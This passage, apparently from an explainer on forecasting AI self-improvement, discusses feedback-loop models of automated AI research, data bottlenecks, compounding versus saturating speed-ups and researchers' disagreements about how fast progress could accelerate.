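| Cunningham and colleagues, bottleneck model | A separate input to AI capabilities, held fixed |
| Cunningham and colleagues, economic model | A separate input that grows as AI brings in more money |
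| Cunningham and colleagues, numerical estimate | No separate term |

In their core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities around the loop to get its strength, then adjust for how much harder new ideas become to find. Without more people or compute, progress accelerates if the adjusted strength is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

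These forecasters estimate that AI progress will accelerate only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has added about 9%. The feedback loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be, though this estimate is rough and the loop seems to be getting stronger.

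None of these versions gives AI a direct way to generate its own data. In the economic model, better AI increases revenue or economic output, which pays for more data. The same algebra could include a direct link. Leaving out the other economic effects, the condition for acceleration would become

core loop + (effect of capability on new data × effect of data on capability) > 1

With the core loop at 0.6, the new term would have to exceed 0.4. If a model that is 1% more capable produced useful data 1% faster, then 1% more data would have to make the next model more than 0.4% more capable. The loop adds almost nothing when new data mostly repeat what a model already knows, because such data barely improve capability. The calculation may also count some gains twice, because existing measures of algorithmic progress already include improvements in data.

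The difference between a loop that compounds and one that saturates can be hard to see at first. Suppose each round makes AI research faster by a fraction g. The total speed-up after n rounds is

S = (1 + g₁)(1 + g₂) … (1 + gₙ)

If every round makes research 20% faster, it is about 6.2 times as fast after ten rounds. If the first round makes it 20% faster but each later gain is half the one before, it never becomes more than 1.46 times as fast. After two rounds the two speeds are 1.44 and 1.32 times the original, which would be difficult to tell apart in practice. Many published language-model loops ran for only a few rounds, so they give little basis for choosing between these projections.

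A loop might also accelerate progress in algorithms while a shortage of data holds back AI's wider abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output. Their model can represent this outcome, but it doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Money from AI could strengthen the feedback by paying for further research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback from economic growth. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes explosive within six years. This result includes the economic feedback as well as a software explosion.

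A METR note (2026) by two of the researchers behind the Cunningham model lists data among several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Disagreements about Go and about AI research

Two of these disagreements concern the precedents themselves. The first is whether AlphaZero's success in several games is evidence about AI's ability to invent learning algorithms. The second is whether the gains from language-model loops compound or stop after a few rounds. Researchers could get evidence on the second question from longer and better-controlled training runs, without automating any AI research.

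Reed's and McIntyre's objections would remain even if every such run succeeded, because they concern how much of AI research people can record or check, how many experts are available, and how long it takes to turn their knowledge into training data. Davidson's hope for human-level learning efficiency is a forecast about future research, since no existing training loop has achieved it.

Genewein and colleagues go further and say that recursive self-improvement has no historical precedent that forecasters could fit a model to. They think AI capabilities could explode, taper off fairly quickly or do anything in between. Most of the people Transformer describes agree that AI will eventually transform the world, but disagree about when. Optimists think this could begin within months of AI automating its own research, while sceptics think the necessary advances could take five years, 20 years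 or longer.
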